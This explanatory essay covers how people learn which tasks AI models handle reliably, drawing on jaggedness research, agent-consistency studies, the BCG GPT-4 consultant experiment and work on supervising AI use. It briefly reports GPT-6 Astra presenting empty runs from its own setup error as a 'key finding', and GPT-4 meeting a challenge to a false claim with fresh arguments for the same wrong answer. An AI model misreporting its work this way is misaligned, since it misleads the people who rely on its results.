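# How people learn which tasks AI models handle reliably, and how experienced staff supervise AI use

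## What a user has to learn, and when checking is worth the cost

AI models such as Claude and ChatGPT answer factual questions, write software and analyse data. Much of their output is very good, but some of it is wrong, so users have to decide whether to use an answer as it stands, check it first, or do the work without AI. This decision is difficult because a model may do expert work on one task and fail at another that most people would call no harder, so users can't judge its reliability only by how hard a task seems. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, after the "jagged frontier" described in a 2023 experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. To use a model well, a person has to learn its reliability map, which is how often it succeeds on each kind of task. Gans formalises this idea in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026).

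*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes measuring a model's jaggedness, or how uneven its abilities are, by comparing it with people. The model's score on each task is the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the human average, and the spread of those scores is its jaggedness index. A model that beat people by the same margin on every task would have an index of zero. In the paper's worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, and the index fell to 0.91. Two tests are far too few to describe a model, and the figures are meant only to illustrate the method, but they show that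 a model's reliability on different tasks can change a good deal from one release to the next.

### Jaggedness in autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separate proof checkers accepted the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports further checks, which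 finished without an error, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The research group Epoch AI got much worse results when it gave leading models the kind of work its own staff do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

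*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one failure, Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they may produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Yet Astra held the record on Epoch's mathematics index, with a score of 170, according to *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee). It also led Fable on the overall index, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167, so a programmer who chose by the overall ranking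 would have picked the weaker model for programming.

Chatbots have also given wrong answers to questions that any election office can answer. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven AI products tested on voters' questions. McQue (2026) reported the results for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to a summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October's data were wrong or out of date. But the rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT, so a Claude user who relied on the average would have badly underestimated the risk of error. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.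 Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version.

These plain factual errors complicate Ethan Mollick's claim in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, was writing about long projects with the newest model, where the claim is plausible. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, "a fifteen-week course website with tests". The model fixed each fault he pointed out within minutes, but it detected none of them itself. Faults of taste and judgement are harder to catch than a wrong date because the user can't check them against a reference.

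### Why an average does not settle the case in hand

A user who knows that a model is right 80% of the time still does not know which answers are wrong, or even whether the errors follow a pattern. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in agents, AI systems that take actions with tools, such as running commands or issuing refunds. They run an agent several times on each task and compute (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at the task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They average the results over all the tasks to measure the agent's consistency.

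Two agents can each be right 80% of the time on ten tasks but differ in consistency. If one succeeds every time on eight tasks and fails every time on the other two, its consistency is 1. If the other succeeds in four runs out of five on every task, its consistency is 0.36. A user can learn not to give the first agent the two tasks it fails. Experience with the second agent won't reveal a safe task, because every output has the same one-in-five chance of being wrong.

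Real agents show a good deal of the second pattern. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistance and customer service tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. For many models, rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could change the outcome. The study predates the models of autumn 2026, which may be more consistent, but over the two years it covers, consistency improved much less than accuracy.

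### Mental models and reliance

Users can't directly see which tasks an AI handles reliably. Each has a mental model, a set of beliefs about where the AI succeeds and fails, which may be wrong. Calibration is the match between how often a person expects the AI to be right and how often it is right. Someone who expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, when it is in fact right 80% of the time, is well calibrated overall but may still not know which answers to doubt.

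A model's stated confidence is some help to the user, but it can't replace the user's own judgement of the task. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' ratings match their success rates much better than older models' ratings do. But on general assistance tasks, newer agents were not noticeably better at rating their successes higher than their failures, and some of the newest were worse.

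That judgement leads to one of four results:

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output or not asking for output that would have been correct. A user who accepts the right proportion of answers can still make both mistakes. If 80 of 100 answers are correct and a user accepts 80 at random, the user will on average accept 16 wrong answers and reject 16 correct ones, making 32 mistakes. Accepting all 100 would produce only 20. Rejecting some answers helps only if the user can tell good answers from bad.

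To learn that, a user needs ground-truth feedback, which is information from a source other than the AI about whether its answer was correct. Users who rely on the AI too much sometimes get this feedback without looking for it, when an error surfaces and somebody complains. Those who rely on it too little rarely do, because after doing a job by hand they don't find out what the AI would have produced.

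Morris and colleagues suspect that jaggedness makes people more likely to over-rely on AI models. A user who sees a model do something brilliant may assume that even its weakest work is decent. They link this to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion against other evidence or one's own judgement. They present this over-reliance as a hazard to investigate and do not measure how often it happens.

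### When a check pays

People can't check every AI output, and many outputs aren't worth checking. Whether to check one depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do if it went through, how fully and easily someone could undo it after finding it, and how much time and skill the check takes compared with doing the work oneself.

The voting study illustrates all three. Bot Mutiny reports that 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. That is less than half the share that contained an error, so most of the errors had little consequence. But a voter who turns up the day after the election cannot reverse the mistake, and looking up the date on an official website takes a minute or two.

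Even very hard work can be easy to check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean reduces the need for repeated manual checking of proofs. The Riemann proof is the extreme case, since no one had to read its 17 million lines to know that they were right. Understanding them is much harder. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Epoch's tasks are far more ordinary but harder to check, because no program can certify a research plan. A person has to read the output, judge it and repair each mistake.

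A simple rule combines these quantities. Let p be the chance that the output contains an error, d the chance that the check catches the error if there is one, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of checking. The check pays when

p × d × L > c.

Without the check, the user loses p × L to errors on average. With it, the user spends c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L to the errors it misses. The check therefore reduces the average loss from errors by p × d × L, and it is worth making if that reduction is larger than c.

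Suppose that p is 5%, d is 80% and the check costs $30. If someone can cheaply reverse the error later, L might be $200. The check then saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8 on average, which is less than it costs. If the error is irreversible and L is $50,000, the same check saves $2,000 on average. The break-even point is a loss of $750. L depends heavily on whether the error can be reversed. An agent that deletes a company's database causes a disaster if there is no backup, but only a nuisance if an engineer can restore the data in ten minutes. Keeping a backup lowers L for every future error of this kind, and may be cheaper than checking every command.

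The rule also applies to a second review. If the first check in the $50,000 case finds nothing, the chance of an error drops from 5% to about 1%, and another check of the same quality is worth roughly $417. This assumes the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. A reviewer who looks at the same things in the same way will miss the same errors, so d is close to zero and the second review adds almost nothing.

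The rule uses averages, but *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the severity of agents' failures is heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and some catastrophic. A user who estimates L from the failures seen so far will probably set it too low. For the same reason, Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score, since an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Where a loss would ruin a person or firm, a check may be worth more than the rule implies. The rule also omits what the user learns from checking. A check against ground truth improves the user's mental model as well as the output, which is a reason to check more in the first weeks with a new model than the rule alone would justify.

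The larger difficulty for users is estimating p and d. With L at $5,000, the check in the example is worth $200. A user who believes that the model errs once in 200 outputs, when it errs once in 20, will value the check at $20 and skip it. Overestimating d is harder to notice, because the user does make the check and feels safer for it. A reviewer who skims and catches 10% of errors, but expects to catch 80%, will let through errors in 4.5% of outputs instead of the expected 1%. Much of the evidence from consultants, programmers, lawyers and doctors concerns how well people make these two estimates.

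### Three kinds of experience

Experience seems likely to help people estimate how reliably an AI model handles a task, but it can mean experience with AI tools, knowledge of the subject or practice in supervising other people. One person may have any of these without the others.

Experience with AI tools is mostly relevant to p. Researchers often measure experience by tenure, meaning how long a person has used a particular product, but long use does not guarantee any feedback on whether the product's answers were correct. Experience also goes out of date. Someone who had learned not to use Gemini 2.5 Pro for visual puzzles would have under-relied on Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's staff had to update their own view of what models can do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch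 has partly automated that step.

Domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the task's subject, mainly raises d and lowers c. When Fable 5.2 drew up a business plan for Mollick, he could compare it with years of his MBA students' plans, and he saw that it assumed infrastructure that did not yet exist. For the Auden course, which was outside his field, he cross-checked the facts himself and with other AI models. In the case of GPT-6 Astra's blank runs, a researcher who has run such experiments would ask at once why a fifth of the answers were missing, but a newcomer, even one who uses AI every day, might well accept the "finding".

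Supervising other people teaches someone how to set a task clearly, which work to sample and when to step in. Organisations rely on these skills when they require a named person, usually someone more senior, to sign off work before it takes effect. Some of this should carry over to AI. But a manager who has watched a junior colleague handle a difficult analysis can usually assume that the colleague will manage the routine parts, and that assumption is unsafe with a jagged model. Morris and colleagues write that a system can be "human-level" on average without being "human-like". A senior engineer with twenty years of practice in judging colleagues may have spent only a few weeks watching how an AI model fails.

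## Consultants at Boston Consulting Group

In May and June 2023, 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) took part in an experiment with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. They were skilled, but none of them could have known GPT-4 well, because it had been available for only about three months. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which they first released in September 2023 and which the journal Organization Science published in March 2026. Consultants who used GPT-4 on tasks that suited it did more work, and did it faster and better. But on a task designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants who used the model gave the wrong answer much more often than colleagues who worked without it.

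### Two projects and three groups

The participants made up about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level, and just over half had been at the firm for a year or less. They had good reason to try hard, because BCG counted honest effort towards their annual bonuses but withheld that credit from the bottom 5%, and it told supervisors who was in the top 20%.

The researchers randomly assigned 385 consultants to a product development project and 373 others to a business case. Each consultant first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. Within each project, the researchers then randomly divided the consultants into three groups. One group worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and the third used GPT-4 and also received videos and documents explaining how to prompt it.

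In the product development project, consultants had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions about developing a shoe, moving from a list of ten ideas for an underserved market to a prototype, a marketing slogan, a press release and the outline of a long article. The researchers had checked beforehand that simple prompts would get useful answers from GPT-4. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the questions almost exactly followed the steps his firm takes.

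BCG and the researchers needed a business case that good consultants could solve but GPT-4 would get wrong if someone just pasted in the instructions. They started from the kind of case the firm uses in job interviews and revised it several times after testing. It concerned a fictional clothing company, Kleding, with a men's, a women's and a children's brand. The chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue, and only one answer was correct. Consultants received a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results and a set of interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words that recommended one brand, defended the choice and suggested what to do with the brand.

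### Why the wrong answer was persuasive

To choose the right brand, consultants had to use details from the interviews to interpret the figures in the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet looked complete, and anyone could rank the three brands from it, but the figures alone led to the wrong choice. GPT-4 had both the figures and the interviews and still recommended the wrong brand.

Suppose, for example, that one brand's sales are growing by 12% a year and another's by 4%. The first looks like the obvious investment. Then a manager mentions in passing during an interview that all of that brand's growth came from opening new stores and that no good sites are left. The slower-growing brand may now be the better choice, even though every number in the spreadsheet is correct.

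In such a case, a consultant who checked GPT-4's figures against the spreadsheet would find them correct but almost certainly miss the error, because it lay in what the recommendation left out. To find it, the consultant had to go back to the interviews, which GPT-4 had apparently dealt with already. In *Why Younger Workers Teaching Generative AI Can Be Risky*, an interview for the human resources association SHRM, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf, one of the researchers, says this weakness surprised the team. They had expected a text-based tool to be at its best with interviews, but its summaries did not separate the important remarks from the background.

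Challenging GPT-4's answers did not always help either. Her co-author Kate Kellogg describes consultants asking it whether the interviewees had really said that the women's brand was better. The reply would contain an apology, an admission that they had not said so, and five new reasons why the women's brand was better anyway. The false statement ought to have lowered the consultants' trust in the whole analysis.

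### What the consultants gained and lost

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe project:** quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| **Shoe project:** questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| **Shoe project:** time to reach the last question | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| **Brand case:** correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| **Brand case:** time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
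| **Brand case:** coherence of the note, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe project, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more questions on average than those without it, reached the last question 25.1% sooner and produced work that business students rated about 32% higher. The students did not know who had used AI. The gain in ratings was slightly larger when experts in shoe design regraded the answers, and smaller, between 12% and 14%, when design students rated each shoe idea separately and only for creativity.

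*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that consultants who scored in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 31%, while those in the upper half improved by 11%. Some of that difference may be a statistical effect, since people who do badly on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next.

On the brand case, 20 of the 129 consultants without AI chose the wrong brand, compared with 35 of the 119 who used GPT-4 and 50 of the 125 who used GPT-4 and received the overview. Across both AI groups, the share of correct answers was 19 percentage points lower than without AI. If the AI users would otherwise have done as well as the consultants without AI, GPT-4 alone reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth, and GPT-4 with the overview reduced it by nearly three-tenths. Most AI users still chose the right brand;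 they could reject bad output, but didn't do so often enough to match the consultants without AI.

Consultants could submit the brand case whenever they liked, and those with GPT-4 spent 7 to 11 minutes less on it than those without. Consultants without GPT-4 probably spent some of the extra time on the interviews, but the researchers measured only total time.

The coherence scores give managers good reason to stop judging juniors' analysis by how well it is written. BCG consultants and business students rated how clear and persuasive each note was, without knowing which brand was correct. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, the notes of those with GPT-4 scored an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than the notes of those without. Among consultants without AI, correct notes scored only about 0.6 points higher than wrong ones. A wrong note written with GPT-4 would therefore usually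 have looked better than a correct note written without it. The estimate rests on only 105 wrong notes.

No client lost money in the experiment, but a real company that backed the wrong brand might spend years and a large budget that it could not easily recover. It might also never discover the mistake, because if the chosen brand did moderately well, nobody would know how much better another would have done. The consultant who relied on the AI would then not learn whether its recommendation was right.

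### The group with the prompting overview did worst

On the shoe project, the overview helped a little. On the brand case, consultants who received it were right 60% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who had GPT-4 alone. The evidence that the overview itself did harm is fairly weak, because the gap is statistically significant only at the 10% level. If the overview made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven. The evidence that the overview did not solve the problem is much stronger, since the group that received it did far worse than the consultants without AI.

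*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own article on the experiment, warns that GPT-4's persuasiveness makes it hard to notice when a task doesn't suit it. The training had covered GPT-4's limitations as well as prompting technique, but BCG suspected that it had made people overconfident in their ability to use the model. BCG added that the result does not mean all training is ineffective.

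Another possible explanation is that the consultants with the overview became better at getting a convincing argument out of GPT-4, and were then convinced by it. They wrote the most coherent notes and finished soonest, which fits this explanation, but the experiment can't separate it from overconfidence. In either case, the training left out what the consultants most needed to know, that GPT-4 was likely to choose the wrong brand when given a spreadsheet and a pile of interviews. They couldn't have learned this from prompting technique, which helps a user get more from a model, or from a general warning that some answers will be wrong.

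According to the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, people did best on the creative work when they did not try to improve what GPT-4 had written. But on the brand case, a consultant who left the output alone would have been wrong. A consultant who spent a month on product ideas might have learned, correctly, that editing GPT-4's work was a waste of time, and then applied that lesson to the next client's accounts.

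### What a single session can show about learning

The experiment measured the mental models people brought with them, but not how those models changed. Consultants did one project with GPT-4 and had no chance to find out whether their recommendation was correct and then try a similar case. The results therefore don't show whether someone who learned that their recommendation was wrong would read the interviews more carefully the next time or stop using AI for analysis altogether.

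The experiment shows that domain expertise was not enough to protect people from GPT-4's mistakes. More than four in five of the consultants without AI solved the case, so the subject was well within the group's competence, yet many of those with GPT-4 failed to use their expertise to reject a confident wrong answer. Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were correct about 12 percentage points less often than the others. That figure covers all three groups together, so it shows that experience at the firm went with better answers, but it does not show whether experience helped people catch GPT-4's mistakes. Openness to new technology made no detectable difference. When the researchers adjusted for how familiar people already were with AI tools, the harm from GPT-4 hardly changed.

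Using a model without feedback may even make calibration worse. *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024) describes a second large experiment that BCG ran, in which consultants worked on coding, statistics and prediction problems and some of them could use ChatGPT. Afterwards, those who had used it were more overconfident about what it could do than those who had not. They had seen it succeed at work that many of them couldn't do alone, so they were badly placed to notice its mistakes.

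The 19-point drop comes from a single case, the brand case, which the designers chose because GPT-4 failed at it, so it doesn't measure how often AI harms consulting work. The participants were also early in their careers, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that more experienced managers might have performed differently.

GPT-4 is also an old model now. The consultants used the version available at the end of April 2023, and the researchers stress that AI may become able to do any given task when a new model appears. We can't tell from the experiment whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would choose the right brand for Kleding. A consultant who has avoided using AI on interview notes since 2023 may well be relying on it too little today. But models still make similar mistakes, as when GPT-6 Astra misread its own blank runs.

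### How junior consultants would reassure their managers

*Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI*, a 2024 working paper by Kellogg, Lifshitz-Assaf and several of the researchers behind the experiment, examines whether junior staff can teach their senior colleagues to use AI. According to MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues*, the researchers interviewed 78 of the 244 consultants who had used GPT-4 on the business case. The interviews took place in July and August 2023. Those interviewed were junior consultants with one or two years of experience, and their managers had at least five.

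The topic came from early interviews, in which junior consultants said they wanted to use GPT-4 but did not know how their managers would react. The researchers then asked them whether using AI might create challenges in working with their managers, and how they would deal with those challenges. The juniors expected their managers to worry that the output would be inaccurate, that nobody could explain how the model reached it, that it would not fit the client's situation, and that people would stop thinking for themselves. They shared these concerns to some extent but expected their managers to consider them harder to solve than the juniors themselves did.

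The researchers compared the juniors' remedies with what specialists in generative AI recommended at the time. Kellogg set out the main differences in the SHRM interview:

| Managers' expected worry | Juniors' remedies | Specialists' remedies |
|---|---|---|
| **Inaccurate output** | Managers review prompts and answers; the team agrees when AI is reliable | Test the model on each subtask; use a more accurate model or one that links to its sources; monitor its answers |
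| **No clear explanation** | Explain the model's logic to managers | Don't use AI where the work requires an explanation |
| **Poor fit with the client's situation** | Use AI only where context matters little | Give the model relevant documents and tested prompts |
| **Over-reliance** | Train users to take responsibility for their work | Make the software show uncertainty and prompt users to reflect |

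The paper calls the juniors' remedies "novice" tactics for three reasons. First, the juniors did not understand the technology deeply. For example, they overestimated its accuracy and did not realise how much a model improves when it has the right documents. Second, they wanted to change people's habits when changing the software might work better. Third, they focused on their own projects, when the firm could set rules for everyone or demand better information from the model's developer.

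### How strong is the charge?

The experiment's results support part of this argument. The juniors suggested training users, but the consultants who had received the overview did worst. They also suggested having managers review the work, but a manager who read only the final note would often have been impressed even when it was wrong. A manager who read every prompt and answer might have found the mistake, but Kellogg considers this hopelessly impractical because the number of exchanges would soon overwhelm anyone.

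The specialists' remedies also have problems. Links to sources would have exposed an invented quotation, but they would not have shown a consultant which interview GPT-4 had given too little weight, because every link in a misleading analysis can be genuine. Testing each subtask looks more promising, because it would have revealed that GPT-4 wrote well and handled interviews badly. But someone has to repeat the tests when a new model comes out, and the study did not test any of these remedies.

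The interview questions may also have produced some of the results. Junior staff asked about challenges in their "collaboration with managers" will probably talk about their managers and their team. The juniors had no power to redesign the firm's software or negotiate with OpenAI, and may have thought it pointless to suggest either. Lifshitz-Assaf is sympathetic, saying that they were thinking at the level the firm had trained them to and did not have their managers' accountability. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the juniors' answers in the study's appendix and judged that they seemed to have a basic grasp of what could go wrong. It thought their advice was not necessarily wrong, but relied too much on people's judgement and too little on the system.

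More importantly, the study compared juniors with AI specialists, of whom most firms have few, and had no comparison group of managers. A partner with twenty years in consulting might have known even less about GPT-4 and proposed the same remedies, or banned it. The interviews therefore give firm reason to doubt that juniors are enough, but no reason to think that seniors would do better without them.

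### Who should teach whom

There were good reasons to learn from juniors before AI. Roberto (2024), a management scholar discussing the paper on his blog, cites Stephen Barley's well-known study of radiology, in which senior radiologists learned a great deal from more junior staff. Juniors do most of the hands-on work, have fewer management duties, are less attached to old methods and have little to lose by looking like beginners. According to MIT Sloan's *No shortcuts for Generative AI Upskilling* (2024), the main obstacle to learning from juniors in the past was that seniors felt their status was under threat.

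The unevenness of AI models' abilities seems to strengthen this case. Nobody can work out from first principles which tasks a model handles reliably, and a course written in January may be wrong by June. The people who try the most tasks ought to discover a model's weaknesses first, and a manager who ignores these people will learn of the weaknesses later, probably from a client.

But people who try many tasks still need to find out which answers were right. A junior who has used GPT-4 on fifty analyses, and whose managers praised most of them, has learned which outputs managers like. The brand case suggests that managers' approval may be a poor guide to which outputs were correct. Many of the juniors had also just seen GPT-4 generate arguments for a wrong recommendation, and Kellogg says those arguments persuaded them. Their enthusiasm makes them excellent guides to what a model can do,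 but it may make them less reliable about its limits.

Seniors have a different advantage. They have seen more projects fail, and are more likely to remember that a brand's sales figures once hid a problem that only the store managers knew about. Software teams already seem to draw on this kind of experience. Juniors interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) now ask senior colleagues whether something is correct more often than how to do it, and senior engineers in *From Junior to Senior* (2026) steered AI tools using instincts they had formed before AI. A senior who answers such questions well gives the junior feedback that the model cannot. But the senior still has to know the subject and, like the junior, avoid being swayed by the model's fluent prose.

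The paper's title is harsher than Kellogg's own view. Asked whether firms should stop relying on younger staff for informal training, she told SHRM that people absolutely should learn from juniors, who are close to the work and experiment most. She objects to leaders who leave everything to them. The advice on what leaders should do instead is less consistent. In Warwick Business School's *No short cuts to success*, Lifshitz-Assaf says that senior professionals "require proper training". In the SHRM interview, she calls it "really problematic" to expect proper, traditional training, because the technology is changing too fast for a three-month course and a certificate. The two statements are consistent only if the training is a continuing series of tests.

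She and Kellogg recommend that teams across a firm try AI on important tasks in a structured way, and that a central group compare the results and spread what works. Kellogg wants every kind of job represented in that group, including administrative staff, who often see the problems a new process creates for others but don't mention them unless they have a formal role. UC Santa Barbara's *Inverted apprenticeships*, which covers research on seniors who learn new technology through juniors, says these arrangements work less well when leaders are indecisive about the technology. It also advises firms to reward seniors for learning it, so that they don't see themselves as competing with their juniors.

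The BCG experiment is a good model for such tests. Senior consultants supplied a case with a known answer and a detail they knew a careless analyst would miss, and junior consultants worked on it with GPT-4. When the researchers compared the junior consultants' answers with the known one, BCG learned something about GPT-4 that its consultants had not been able to learn on their own. A smaller firm could run a similar test on a dozen old projects whose outcomes it knows, and repeat it whenever it changes models. The hard part is finding the projects, because consultants often leave before anyone knows whether their advice was right.

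## Experiments on judging an AI from a few of its answers

Nobody can test an AI model on every task, so users watch it handle a few and guess about the rest. The BCG experiment showed that people can trust a model on a task it handles badly, but it didn't show how they form that trust. Several experiments since 2023 have examined this, and they suggest that people judge an AI's answers much as they would judge a colleague's, which often leads them to guess wrong about what else it can do.

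### Why a rule that works for people misleads

Suppose a manager thinks a new analyst is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong analysts solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak analysts solve 70% and 20%. If the analyst fails an easy problem, the chance that she is strong drops from 50% to 14%, because strong analysts fail only 5% of easy problems and weak ones fail 30%. Failing a hard problem lowers the chance only to 33%. Solving a hard problem raises it from 50% to 75%, but solving an easy one raises it only to 58%. The manager is therefore right to pay most attention to failures on easy problems and successes on hard ones.

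This reasoning doesn't work for an AI model whose success is only weakly related to how hard people find a problem. If a strong model fails 5% of problems and a weak one fails 30%, at every level of difficulty, then failing an easy problem is no stronger evidence of a weak model than failing a hard one.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people apply the rule to AI anyway. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everyone got right.

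In the experiment, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted that of a randomly chosen person. Each participant estimated the chance of success on one problem, saw the result on a different problem, and then revised the estimate. Before seeing any result, participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. Their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person (slopes of 0.32 and 0.65). Accurate expectations for ChatGPT would hardly have fallen at all. After seeing a result, participants lowered their estimates more for a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and raised them more for a success on a hard problem than on an easy one.

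Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection. In their model, a user's idea of how hard a task is for the AI equals

λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI).

At λ = 0 the user knows exactly which tasks are hard for the AI, and at λ = 1 the user treats the AI as a person. Values in between are reasonable for someone who knows little about AI and has to start from something. A λ above 0 causes harm when a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for the AI.

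Projection can also discourage people from using a good tool. The same researchers ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice on pregnancy and parenting. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, but some don't answer the question asked. About 900 current or expecting parents saw real examples of these mistakes. One group saw mistakes that a person might have made, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. The other saw stranger mistakes, comparable to answering that question with advice on baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. Afterwards, 49% of the first group but only 39% of the second asked for a link to the chatbot rather than to parenting articles. The first group was also more likely to use the chatbot, at 3.3% against 1.3%, though that is only about 15 people against 6.

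### How people generalise from one answer to another

Users also have to apply what they learn about an AI model in one subject to other subjects. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of these inferences the human generalisation function. Its inputs are a question, the model's answer to it and a second question. Its output is a person's belief about whether the model will answer the second question correctly.

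The researchers asked people online to estimate how likely an unnamed AI model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them how the model had answered another question and asked them to revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 standard AI tests on subjects from law to logic puzzles. In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimate. For example, someone who sees a model correctly answer a question about a television sitcom learns nothing about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages, using responses from earlier stages to pick pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 examples.

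The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. It scored 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was correct scored 0.60. BERT predicted that people were more likely to change their minds after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

Some of the inferences people made were badly wrong. After seeing Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, solve an economics problem, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match but failed an almost identical puzzle, though a reasonable person would have expected it to solve both.

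These inferences explain how a more capable model can be worse to use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user may judge the first correctly and wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics.

Suppose the user has ten questions of each kind. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all ten correctly. The user gives the second model all 30, and it answers 20 correctly and ten wrongly. If a correct answer is worth $1 and a wrong one costs k dollars, the first model earns $10 and the second earns 20 − 10k dollars. The second is the better choice only when a wrong answer costs less than $1.

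To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared BERT's predictions of what people would believe with what eight models got right. Let y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the person's belief, between 0 and 1, that it will answer correctly. Each prediction scores

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

which rewards confidence in correct answers and doubt about wrong ones. The weight α sets how much it matters to doubt the wrong answers. At α = 1 the score suits someone who uses a model whenever it is more likely than not to be right, and at α = 99 someone who insists on being 99% sure. The researchers then divided the total by the highest one possible for that model, so that scores run from 0 to 1.

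| | Score for a user who needs 50% confidence | Score for a user who needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| **Llama-2, largest version** | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| **Alpaca, a small model** | 0.466 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 ranked first for the user who needs 50% confidence and last for the user who needs 99%. Alpaca's ranks were the reverse. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that people use them where they shouldn't.

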